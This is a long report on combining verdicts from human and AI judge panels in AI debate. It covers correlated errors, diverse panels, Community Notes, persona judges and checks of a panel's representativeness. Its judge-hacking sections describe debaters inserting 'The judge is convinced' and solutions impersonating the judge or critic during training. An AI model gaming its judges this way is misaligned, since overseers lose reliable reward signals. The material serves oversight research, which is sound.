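Independence is the least realistic of Condorcet's assumptions. Judges on a panel read the same transcript, and many of them learned what they know from the same sources, so a single misleading argument can fool most of them at once. Statisticians measure this with the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges are always wrong together. If the correlation is ρ, a panel of n judges is worth only

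n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 11 judges are worth 11 ÷ 4 = 2.75. Adding more judges hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3.

This figure describes how precisely the panel's votes measure the average judge's opinion. It doesn't translate directly into the accuracy of a majority vote, which depends on how the judges' errors cluster. Suppose a quarter of all questions are misleading, and each judge has a 15% chance of being right on those and a 75% chance on the rest. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, and the correlation between two judges' errors is about 0.28. The majority of an 11-judge panel is then right 72% of the time, compared with 75% for independent judges. But the majority of a 101-judge panel is right just 75% of the time, compared with 98% for independent judges, because it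 is almost always wrong on the misleading questions.

A diverse panel can do better if different questions mislead different members. Suppose that 99 judges come in equal numbers from three backgrounds, and that a different quarter of the questions misleads each group. Every judge is still right 60% of the time, but on any question at least two-thirds of the panel each have a 75% chance of being right, so the majority is right about 92% of the time.

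Diversity doesn't always help, though. With only two backgrounds in equal numbers, the majority would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 75% for a panel from one background. On half the questions, most of one group would choose the wrong answer and a quarter of the other group would join them, and together they would narrowly outvote the rest. Mixing judges therefore works best when only a fairly small part of the panel makes each mistake. A developer rarely knows in advance who will make which mistakes, so it seems safer to draw judges from many backgrounds than from two in equal numbers.

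### An experiment with groups of human judges

Carro and colleagues tested several ways of combining verdicts in a 2026 study with 507 human participants. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. For each of 100 narrower subjects within these, the researchers wrote a true statement and a false one of similar length and detail. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, each argued for one of the statements over three rounds, in turns of at most 100 words, without knowing what the judge believed. Each time participants chose a statement, they also rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

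Single judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate because 19 of the 92 people in this condition switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only four switched the other way. Most of the improvement came from people who began with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while that of people with a true belief rose from 62% to 70%, though neither change was statistically significant by itself. The people who gained most were still wrong more often than right, and under Condorcet's theorem, larger panels of such judges are less accurate than smaller ones.

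The researchers formed 72 hypothetical panels of three from people in three of the experiments who had read the same debate, and calculated how each panel would have voted. They used a simple majority vote and then a vote that gave more weight to more confident judges. In two of the experiments, participants later discussed the debate, either with other people or with two AI models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each stage.

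| Judges | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judges | 41.3 | 57.6 | |
| Groups of three, simple majority | 43.1 | 62.5 | |
| Groups of three, weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | |
| People who then talked to other people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| People who then talked to two AI models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

The gains from debate in the first three rows are statistically significant, and those in the last two are not. Weighted voting had the highest final accuracy, but it beat a simple majority by only two groups out of 72 (47 correct, or 65.3%, against 45, or 62.5%). It was also two groups ahead before the debate, so both rules gained 14 correct groups. The experiment supports voting after a debate, but it doesn't show whether developers should weight the votes.

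Voting also improved accuracy by about as much as Condorcet's theorem predicts. Across the three experiments that supplied the votes, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. The majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time.

A group's make-up affected its accuracy much more than the voting rule did. Under a simple majority, groups in which most members started with a true general belief were right 83% of the time after the debate, compared with 42% for groups in which most started with a false one. The study deliberately used equal numbers of the two kinds of group, 36 of each. If most of the public held the false belief, a panel that matched the public would usually start with a majority who held it too.

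Confident judges were more often right after a debate. When Carro and colleagues pooled judges from the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3% were right, compared with 75% of those who gave a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of the judges were that confident. After consultancy, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 without any gain in accuracy, so a developer can't assume that confidence indicates accuracy under every protocol.

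### Does it help if judges talk before they vote?

In the experiment, participants who discussed a debate did so in groups of two to four, in an online chat lasting three to ten minutes. One of the researchers acted as a neutral coordinator and encouraged everyone to take part. After the discussion, about 5% of participants had moved from wrong to right and slightly more had moved from right to wrong, so accuracy stayed almost the same, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A developer who wants to weight votes by confidence should therefore record it before the judges talk.

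The other discussion groups had one person and two AI models, and each model argued for one of the statements. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points after these discussions, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

The chats were short and the groups small, so these results don't show that discussion is useless. Carro and colleagues cite work by Navajas and colleagues in which even one-minute discussions in small groups improved a crowd's collective accuracy. But the judges in this experiment had all read the same six arguments before they talked. Judges would have more to tell one another if they had different information, which a developer could arrange by giving each judge a different part of the evidence or by letting each question the debaters separately.

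The researchers also ran discussions among AI judges, some of which they had instructed to hold false beliefs. Accuracy rose from 58.3% after the debate to 64.3% after discussion in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, while it went from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of one model. The difference between these two changes was significant. With three judges, the difference was in the same direction but wasn't significant. Single-model panels also weren't reliably more accurate with seven members than with three, as one would expect if copies of a model make the same mistakes.

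Conformity seems to be part of the problem with uniform panels. On three-member uniform panels, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time, while those in the majority did so 8% of the time. When the panel had to agree, the minority gave way 54% of the time and the panel's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Minority judges who were right gave way somewhat more often than those who were wrong, though the difference wasn't significant. Human panels may behave differently, but this result is a reason to test how requiring a unanimous verdict affects accuracy before adopting that rule.

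Carro and colleagues call their findings about panels preliminary. The diverse AI panels differed from the uniform ones both in using different models and in giving the judges different personas, such as a religious person or a lifelong Republican, so it's unclear which difference made discussion useful. The researchers tried only two panel sizes for AI judges and never tested voting in diverse AI panels. They also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts in each field check them. Because all the questions had correct answers, the study can't show how to combine verdicts about values.

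### Choosing a rule for questions of value

On a question of fact, the minority on a panel is often mistaken, and outvoting it removes errors. On a question such as the teacher's dilemma, outvoting the minority removes its values. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. In the example of a population that favours answer A over B by 60% to 40%, three possible rules give these results:

| Rule | A wins | B wins | No verdict |
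|---|---|---|---|
| One judge drawn at random | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Majority of 11 judges drawn at random | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0% |
| At least nine of 11 must agree | 11.9% | 0.6% | 87.5% |

Majority voting cuts the minority's share of the verdicts from 40% to about 25%, even though every panel is drawn from the same representative pool. By Condorcet's theorem, this makes the verdicts more accurate if the majority's answer is correct, but if neither answer is correct, it shifts influence from the minority to the majority.

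Requiring nine votes out of 11 protects a minority of three or more from being overruled, but it leaves most debates without a result. The outcome of those debates then depends on what the system does by default. If it keeps its existing answer, the rule favours whoever likes that answer.

A developer could also reward each debater according to its share of the votes, so that A's debater receives about 0.6 and B's about 0.4. The reward then reflects the size of the minority in each debate, but the minority still has no influence over the final answer, because training would push debaters towards A, as it does with single judges.

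No rule in the table is neutral. A majority may be fair enough for matters of style, but a high threshold is easier to defend when someone's basic rights are at stake. Whichever rule the developer uses, she should keep each judge's verdict, because no one can apply a different rule later if only the overall result was recorded.

### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to use such records for tasks like deciding whether an online comment is toxic. A model is trained to predict how each annotator would label a comment, given its text and what is known about the annotator, whereas the usual method predicts the majority's label. The user then chooses the make-up of a jury, for example by reserving half of the seats for women or a quarter for people from a particular ethnic group. The system draws annotators who fit these seats from its data, predicts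 each one's label and combines the predictions. It repeats the draw many times so that the outcome doesn't depend on which annotators happened to be picked.

The choice of jury can reverse a verdict, as in the lynching example from the safety ratings. When a single model is trained on the majority's label, this choice is hidden in the training data. With jury learning, someone has to choose the jury openly and can see how a different jury would change the verdict. In a study by Gordon and colleagues, the juries that practitioners composed changed 14% of the classifier's decisions.

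This openness is the method's main advantage for a developer who wants to represent several populations. With one set of recorded verdicts, she could give deaf people more seats on questions about deafness. But the method doesn't determine who should have the seats, and a user could choose a jury that was sure to agree with him. The method also relies on predicting individuals' verdicts, which is hardest for groups with few people in the data. If the data include only three members of a group, filling a quarter of every jury from that group mostly repeats those three people's opinions.

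### Community Notes

The social network X, formerly Twitter, uses a different rule for Community Notes, a system in which volunteers add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate how helpful each note is, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another both rate it highly. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) described the method in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name. In simplified form, it explains each rating as a sum:

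rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The system estimates these terms from the ratings, without asking anyone about politics. If two people tend to like the same notes, it assigns them similar viewpoints. When a note gets high ratings only from people on one side, the last term accounts for most of its support and the helpfulness term stays low. When people on both sides like a note, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, so the helpfulness term rises. The network publishes the note if that term is high enough.

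Suppose that 80 raters lean left and 20 lean right. One note appeals to 90% of the left and 20% of the right, and another appeals to 65% of each. The first has 76 supporters and the second has 65, so a simple count would favour the first, but the Community Notes rule would favour the second. The rule would still favour the second if the pool had 50 raters from each side, so it is useful when a developer can't recruit a balanced pool. It can also detect a division in values that demographic quotas would miss.

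A developer could use a similar rule in debate by grouping judges according to their past verdicts and giving the full reward only to a debater who persuades judges from different groups. A debater would then gain little from appealing to one side's prejudices. Anthropic's scoring rule for its public constitution works on the same principle, since a statement had to win support in both groups of participants.

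However, rules of this kind leave out whatever the clusters can't agree on. A minority can veto the majority's answer but can't get its own answer chosen. If raters on a social network can't agree on a note, the post goes uncorrected, but an assistant has to say something when a user asks about the cheating student. These rules also protect only the minorities that the system can detect. A system with a single scale of viewpoints finds the largest division among the raters, which is often between left and right. Deaf people may disagree with everyone else about a question that concerns them, but they would be spread along that scale and would have no veto.

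### Can a diverse panel resist judge hacking?

The discussion so far has assumed that judges' mistakes are fixed, but debaters can also learn to cause them, which is called judge hacking. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, for example, a model that faced a judge model without a critic learned to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced" into its answers. Human judges would probably see through that trick, but they have other weaknesses.

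According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors by judges could allow a dishonest debater to win, and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. But if the jurors share a bias, a majority vote preserves the error and a larger jury doesn't help.

Condorcet's arithmetic shows why both claims are plausible. If a trick fools a third of all judges and the rest always side with the honest debater, it wins a third of the time before one randomly drawn judge. It wins only about 12% of the time before a panel of 11 that votes by majority, so a debater has much less reason to learn it. But a trick that fools 60% of judges wins 60% of the time against one judge and 75% of the time against the panel. A majority vote therefore protects against weaknesses that a minority of judges have, but increases the reward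 for exploiting weaknesses that most judges share.

Diversity helps if it means that fewer judges on a panel share each weakness. A panel of lawyers might all give too much credit to a confident citation, and a panel of engineers might do the same with a precise number. On a mixed panel, neither trick would fool everyone. However, a debater only has to fool a majority, and it can use a citation and a number in the same speech. Training might also lead it to exploit weaknesses that nearly everyone has, such as a preference for fluent arguments. A diverse panel therefore makes judge hacking harder but still possible, and nobody knows how much harder.

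The human results in Carro and colleagues' study don't settle this, because the debaters weren't trained against the judges and had to defend fixed statements. The study measured how panels cope with ordinary arguments, whereas Voudouris, Witte and Akata are more concerned with the worst argument a debater could find.

### Designing debates to tolerate some errors

If no panel can eliminate shared mistakes, a developer can try to design the debate so that a few such mistakes don't change the result. Irving proposes one way in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. The debaters break the dispute into smaller questions that people can answer. Irving assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction, ε, of such questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

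Bob can then choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes. In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives whatever Bob replaces. Suppose she claims that a bridge is safe, and her argument is a chain of ten answers that must all be right. Bob can defeat her by replacing one of them. If she also has load tests and inspection records that each establish the claim separately, Bob has to break all three arguments without exceeding his limit.

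The limit on a judge's error rate depends on which questions are counted. An engineer may be right about 99% of the questions she meets at work, but trained debaters could steer her towards strange questions she would almost never meet otherwise, and she could get nearly all of those wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't guarantee safety in a debate.

In practice, Bob also can't list every question he wants to reject. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. The developer can test the copy on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But the copy would have to plan much of Bob's strategy in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid this.

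Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI alignment, raised two objections in a comment on the proposal. The first is that nobody can measure ε for the questions that matter most, because they have no known answers to compare with the human ones. The second is that Bob may have too much power even when ε is tiny. Dai gives the example of debating whether a particular computer program will ever stop running. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs, so Bob could replace every one of them and stay within his limit. Alice would lose unless she could prove her claim without the judge's help.

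Irving replied only to the first objection and made two suggestions. A developer could sometimes get more accurate answers by giving a question to a larger or more expert team with more time, and use those answers to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. The developer could also raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it a little. Irving admits that the second option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by what keeps the debates useful rather than by what is safe.

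The first suggestion is more promising, but it works only if the expert team doesn't share the ordinary judges' mistakes. If both hold the same false belief, they will agree, and the developer will set ε too low. On questions of value, an ordinary judge who disagrees with the expert team may not be mistaken.

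## Can an AI model stand in for a representative panel?

Having even a small panel judge a million debates would cost too much, so a developer who wants representative verdicts throughout training will have to get most of them from a model. She can train a judge model on the verdicts of representative people, or prompt a general-purpose model to judge as a person of a given background would.

### Learning from the panel's verdicts

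Suppose 100 representative judges decide the debate about the cheating student, and 60 of them say the teacher should ignore the cheating. The judge model has to learn a probability, q, for that verdict. A common training rule gives the model a penalty of −log q whenever the recorded verdict is "ignore it" and −log(1 − q) whenever it is the opposite. If the developer records only the majority's verdict, the penalty is −log q, which is smallest at q = 1. If she records all 100 verdicts, the average penalty is

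−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 0.6. A model trained on majorities therefore learns to treat this debate as if all 100 judges had agreed.

Training a model on every verdict preserves how the judges split but not why. A prediction of 60% could mean that people hold firm, opposing views, or that nearly everyone finds the question close.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use a range of scores to show that ratings conflict. Some of the models in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) similarly predict the standard deviation of people's ratings, a measure of how widely they vary, as well as the average. But a divided public can have the same average and standard deviation as one that mostly agrees. Suppose people rate an answer from 0 to 4. If half give it 1 and half give it 3, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. Both figures are the same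 if three-quarters give it 2 and the rest split evenly between 0 and 4. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that real ratings often form separate clusters. Its model can predict several peaks, and did so more often where people disagreed more. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) also trains judge models to predict the whole distribution of human judgements.

These methods need many verdicts on divisive questions, where existing models do worst. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human ratings per example and compared them with the scores of reward models and AI judges. The scores followed the human ratings much less closely on examples that divided the raters. The researchers suspect that models learn mostly from examples people agree on.

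Even a perfect prediction of a 60/40 split doesn't show who is in the 40%. To find out, a developer could have a model imitate individual judges, as in jury learning, but this is still difficult. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a model that had seen a few of a person's ratings correctly predicted that person's other ratings 49% of the time for harmlessness and 53% for helpfulness. Always guessing the person's most common rating would have been right 50% and 46% of the time, respectively.

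### Judges with a persona

Telling a model whom to imitate takes much less effort, because it requires no verdicts from the people being imitated. The second half of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested this with GPT-4o as the judge. The researchers gave it a persona based on one of their human participants, including her age, education, politics, religion, income and answers to 13 yes-or-no questions about COVID-19, such as whether masks provide real protection.

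| Judge | Correct after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters knew | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters didn't know | 77.3% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that persona judges could provide more reliable oversight than people. That may be true for claims like these, but the result is poor evidence that the personas imitated the human judges well. A perfect imitation would have made the same mistakes as the human judges and been right 70.1% of the time. The personas were right 78.5% of the time on the same claims, so they must have disagreed with the human judges on at least 8.4% of verdicts.

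The actual disagreement was much greater. On the same debates, the persona judges agreed with people 66.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona agreed 67.9% of the time. Two judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% would agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims even if their mistakes were unrelated, so most of the agreement probably arose because both were usually right. In consultancy, however, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. Nobody measured how often people would agree with their own verdicts a month later, so it is unclear how close to 100% a good imitation should get.

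It is also unclear why the personas raised accuracy, since GPT-4o had the same knowledge without them. Perhaps the 13 questions led it to use more of what it knew about COVID-19. Every claim in the study was either true or false, so a persona judge could get every claim about masks right and still misrepresent whether the person it imitates would want masks to be compulsory.

On factual tasks, a good judge shouldn't change its verdict when its persona changes. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models checked other models' answers against known solutions under instructions to be, for example, strict, lenient or safety-minded. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B, one of the best judges, varied by only 0.08 percentage points across six instructions when it gave quick verdicts. A weaker model's accuracy fell by ten percentage points when it was told to be lenient. Qwen3-14B's stability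 is desirable in mathematics, but on a question of value, a model's verdict has to change with its persona when the people those personas represent would disagree.

### Do personas reproduce a group's opinions?

Researchers have tested this more directly by giving models survey questions that real people have answered. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) traces the idea to Argyle and colleagues, who proposed "silicon samples" in 2023 as a cheap substitute for human respondents. It also cites later findings that personas narrow the gap between a model's answers and a real group's but don't close it.

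*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) is the study closest to judging. It uses 43,402 ratings of how intimate, offensive or polite a text was, and compares the predictions of 23 models with the full spread of ratings in each demographic group. It measures how far a model's predicted ratings would have to shift along the five-point scale to match the group's, and converts this distance to a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

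One of their examples is an angry comment about laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model told to answer as a woman put 84% of its prediction on "not offensive at all" and almost nothing on the top two ratings. Its score was 0.67, compared with 0.91 when it answered as a man. Four women are too few to show what women think, but the example shows how a model given a persona can predict mostly one opinion for a group that is divided.

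Without a persona telling them which group to represent, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Among models without instruction training, the average score was 0.089 higher for White raters than for Black raters. Closing that gap would mean moving more than a third of the predicted ratings by one step. Among models trained to follow instructions, the gap was 0.047. Personas seemed to make little difference to these models on average, but they tended to improve the match with majority groups and worsen it with minority groups, especially on offensiveness. A developer who used personas to include minorities could therefore represent them less well than she would have without personas.

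Other studies have measured how much models' answers vary within a group. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), models simulated American survey respondents from their age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Within each party, the spread of simulated answers was 41% to 91% of the spread among real people, depending on the model and the survey. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in models' answers.

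This could reverse a verdict. Suppose 55% of a population supports one party and 45% supports another. If 55% of the first party's supporters and 20% of the second's favour answer A, about 39% of the population favours it. But if every persona gives its own party's majority view, 55% of the simulated panel will favour A. The panel has the right share of each party but reaches the wrong verdict because it has no dissenters within either party. Real models don't remove all the dissenters, so the error would usually be smaller.

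Models sometimes exaggerate the differences between groups, but they can also shrink or reverse them. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), simulated Korean citizens' answers differed from a real survey's by 29 percentage points on average across demographic groups. In 110 comparisons between groups, the simulation got the direction of the difference right in 49 and reversed it in 51, with ten ties. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a persona's entire demographic identity changed the model's answers by less than 2% of their error.

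These findings are compatible if models have strong stereotypes about American party politics and only vague ones about topics such as religion in Korea. The studies also used different models, surveys and prompts, which could explain some of the contrast. Either way, a developer couldn't apply one standard correction, because she would have to shrink some differences between groups and enlarge others. Training on real survey answers seems more promising. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) describes a trained method that reproduced the spread of human answers to two World Values Survey questions better than several alternatives did. But the method requires answers from the groups being simulated, so it doesn't avoid the expense of surveying people.

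### How many independent judges are in an AI panel?

Even a large panel of AI judges may not cancel out its members' mistakes, because those mistakes can be highly correlated. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested the simplest kind of panel, which asks one model for its verdict several times with some randomness. On LLMBar, a set of 419 difficult comparisons between two responses, the correlation between the errors of repeated verdicts was 0.94 to 0.97 for models in the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for models from another company, MiniMax. By the formula for correlated judges, five Qwen3 verdicts are worth at most about 1.05 independent ones. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one verdict and 48.2% with a majority of five.

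Using different models helps, but less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, counting the majority label of 100 people as the right answer. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member (71.8%), whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

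Two other studies found similar losses with larger panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten judges built on openly available models, and *SynthAVE* (2026) examined 21 combinations of model and prompt for labelling products.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five verdicts from one Qwen3 model (Yang and colleagues) | 0.94–0.97 | about 1 |
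| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Ten openly available judges (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | about 0.2 | 3.5 |

In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. A developer would therefore gain more by adding a new family than by adding another prompt for the same model. This is discouraging for persona panels, which usually consist of one model with many prompts. The personas share that model's blind spots, so a debater that learns to exploit one could win over most of the panel at once. The AI panels in Carro and colleagues' study gained from discussion only when they were diverse, and they had different models as well as different personas.

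People also share mistakes, but apparently fewer. On the three sets of short texts that Kohli used, the people's labels were worth as much as those of 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI panel. Those people were not judging debates, where a misleading argument might fool many of them at once. All four studies also measured errors against a standard answer, and questions of value may not have one. If 100 personas all say that the teacher should report the student, the developer can't tell whether the public would agree or whether the model leans that way.

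### Google DeepMind's debate training

Researchers at Google DeepMind have used AI judges to test debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used models as stand-ins for human judges and suggested comparing these AI judges with people. They did not train the debaters. Kenton and colleagues did train the debaters in the company's 2026 experiment on mathematics problems, but they again used an AI judge and no human panel.

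The 2026 experiment measured reward hacking, in which a system gets more reward without doing the task better. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge rewarded it more and more. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

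Kenton and colleagues could detect hacking only because they had an answer key, which let them see accuracy fall as the reward rose. On the teacher's dilemma, the reward might rise because the debater was finding better arguments or because it was learning to flatter the judge, and there would be no accuracy figure to show which. They warn that an AI judge may be much worse at telling sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments on subjective questions. In a blog post, they suggest that a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, could serve as a proxy for the truth on tasks without clear answers. On questions of value, that would measure agreement with the more powerful model, which may not reflect the public's values either.

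A judge could also resist every trick and still be unrepresentative. If it always preferred mercy to fairness, debaters would learn to argue for mercy, and the system would give merciful answers even if the public wanted something else. The training would have worked as intended, so a test for reward hacking wouldn't find the problem.

In the blog post's approach, people would design the rules of debate, audit the results and revise the rules, while models give the verdicts. A representative panel could still have a role, because the rules can contain value judgements. For example, an instruction to prefer the answer that "treats everyone equally" would favour reporting the student. There would be far fewer rules and audits than debates, so the developer could put them to a large panel.

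## How can one check that the judges reflect the population?

Somebody has to check that the judges resemble the target population, whether the verdicts come from the judges themselves or from a model trained on data from them. The cheapest way is to compare the judges' traits with a census. A developer can also measure who declined to take part, ask the judges about their values, or have other members of the public judge the same debates. Each method costs more than the one before it but gives the developer more information about the verdicts.

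### Comparing traits with a census

American courts have compared jury pools with the census for decades. In *Duren v. Missouri* (1979), a leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a county where women could decline jury service simply by asking. Women were 54% of the county's adults, but only 26.7% of the people summoned and 14.5% of those who turned up. Under the test in *Duren*, a defendant must show that the underrepresented group is distinctive, that its share of the pool is not fair and reasonable given its share of the community, and that the selection system caused the shortfall.

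The figures for each stage helped Duren prove the last point. The county sent its first questionnaire to a random sample of voters, and nothing suggested that women were missing at that stage. The questionnaire invited women to opt out, and so did the later summons. The county also treated women who ignored the summons as having opted out. A developer can keep the same kind of record by counting how many people from each group she invited, and how many replied, passed any test and finished.

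Courts use three measures of a shortfall. Suppose a group is 10% of the population and supplies 60 of 1,000 judges, or 6%.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute disparity | 10% − 6% | 4 points |
| Comparative disparity | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |
| z-score | (60 − 100) ÷ √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) | −4.2 |

The z-score compares the shortfall with the variation expected from a random draw. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to a Texas county where 79.1% of the population was Mexican-American. Over 11 years the county had summoned 870 people for grand juries. A random draw would have produced about 688 Mexican-Americans, with a standard deviation of about 12, but the county summoned only 339. That is 29 standard deviations too few, and the Court noted that social scientists become suspicious at two or three.

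A z-score depends heavily on the number of judges. If the group supplied six of 100 judges, the z-score would be −1.3, and chance could easily explain the shortfall. If it supplied 9,700 of 100,000, the z-score would be −3.2, although the shortfall would hardly matter. The z-score therefore helps a developer decide whether chance could plausibly explain a shortfall, but she needs the disparities to see how large the problem is.

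The disparities can also mislead when a group is small. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Berghuis v. Smith* (2010), African-Americans were 7.28% of the people eligible for jury service and 6% of the pool. The absolute disparity was 1.28 points, while the comparative disparity was 18%. The justices called every test imperfect and declined to choose one. According to the National Center for State Courts' *A Primer on Fair Cross Section Jurisprudence* (2010), courts tend to look for an absolute disparity of 10 to 12 points or a comparative disparity of 40% to 50%. A pool could completely exclude a group that is 7% of the population without reaching a ten-point threshold. These thresholds are minimum standards for a lawful trial, and a developer can aim higher.

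A shortfall sometimes has an innocent explanation that a developer can test. In *Castaneda*, the state's lawyer suggested that Mexican-Americans were missing from juries because of differences in education, since jurors had to be literate. The Court replied that Mexican-Americans made up 65% of adults with some schooling, but only 39% of the people the county had summoned. A developer who blames a reading test for an unbalanced pool can likewise compare the pool with the people in the population who would pass the test. Even if the test explains the imbalance, the pool still doesn't reflect the population.

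Other causes are plain mistakes. The National Center for State Courts describes a Connecticut court whose software misread the last letter of "Hartford" as a code meaning "deceased". The court therefore never called anyone from Hartford, the city with the state's largest Hispanic community.

Quotas guarantee that the judges match the population on the traits they cover, so the developer should also compare traits without quotas. If she tests 20 groups, about one will look suspicious by chance. Even a perfect match on every trait is only weak evidence that the judges' views reflect the population's.

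### Measuring who declined

A developer who invites people at random from a population register knows something about the people who ignored her, such as their age and region. She can use this to measure how unequally people responded. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, proposed a statistic for this purpose called the R-indicator, where R stands for representativeness. The developer first estimates each invited person's response propensity, which is the probability that someone with those traits takes part. She then calculates

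R = 1 − 2S,

where S is the standard deviation of the propensities. If everyone is equally likely to respond, S is 0 and R is 1. If half the people always respond and the other half never do, S is 0.5 and R is 0.

Schouten and colleagues show that a higher response rate doesn't guarantee a more representative sample. In a Dutch survey of almost 40,000 people, the response rate rose from 47.2% after one month to 59.7% after two. But people with a parent born abroad, who were 15.0% of those invited, fell from 12.9% of respondents to 12.5%. The second month of interviewing made the sample slightly less representative, perhaps partly because the interviewers spent it telephoning people who had a listed landline.

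R is hard to interpret at the low response rates a developer would get. In the invented example below, graduates are 35% of the population.

| | Graduates who accept | Non-graduates who accept | Graduates in the pool | R | S ÷ average propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-answered survey | 60% | 40% | 45% | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Invitation to judge debates | 5% | 2% | 57% | 0.97 | 0.47 |

The invitation to judge has a nearly perfect R even though it produces the less representative pool. This happens because almost everyone declines, so all the propensities are close to zero and can't differ by much. Dividing S by the average propensity, as in the last column, corrects for this. The result is called the coefficient of variation. On a question that splits the public evenly, unequal response by education could shift the pool's answer by at most half this coefficient, or about 23 percentage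 points for the invitation to judge.

The developer can also calculate R for a skill test by counting the people who pass as respondents. For the reading test in the earlier invented example, R is 0.52. But she can't calculate R for an open advertisement, because nobody knows who saw it and didn't respond.

R also covers only the traits that she knows for everyone. Roberts, Vandenplas and Herzing (2020), in *A Validation of R-Indicators as a Measure of the Risk of Bias*, tested whether R is informative about attitudes. They used the Swiss part of the European Social Survey, a study of values in which about 53% of the people invited gave an interview. A follow-up survey had put some of the same questions to people who hadn't taken part, so the researchers could compare the two groups' views. They found R useful as a rough summary of the risk of bias. But a greater imbalance in traits didn't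 always mean a greater imbalance in views, and correcting for the first didn't always correct the second.

The follow-up is worth copying. A developer could ask everyone who declines to judge to answer two or three questions about their values instead, which takes a minute. Some people would refuse that too, but the developer would learn something about a group that every other method leaves out.

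### Asking the judges about their values

A developer can also give her judges questions from an established survey, such as the European Social Survey or the World Values Survey, and compare their answers with the public's. She should choose questions that bear on the debates and that she didn't use to recruit or weight the judges. The wording has to match the original survey, and the judges should answer before their first debate, in case judging changes their views. This check could detect an excess of technology enthusiasts that age quotas miss, if one of the questions concerns technology.

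For each question, the statistic is the difference between the judges' answers and the public's, with a margin of error. The 95% margin on an answer that a share p of n people give is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

The table gives the margins, in percentage points, for an answer that half the people give.

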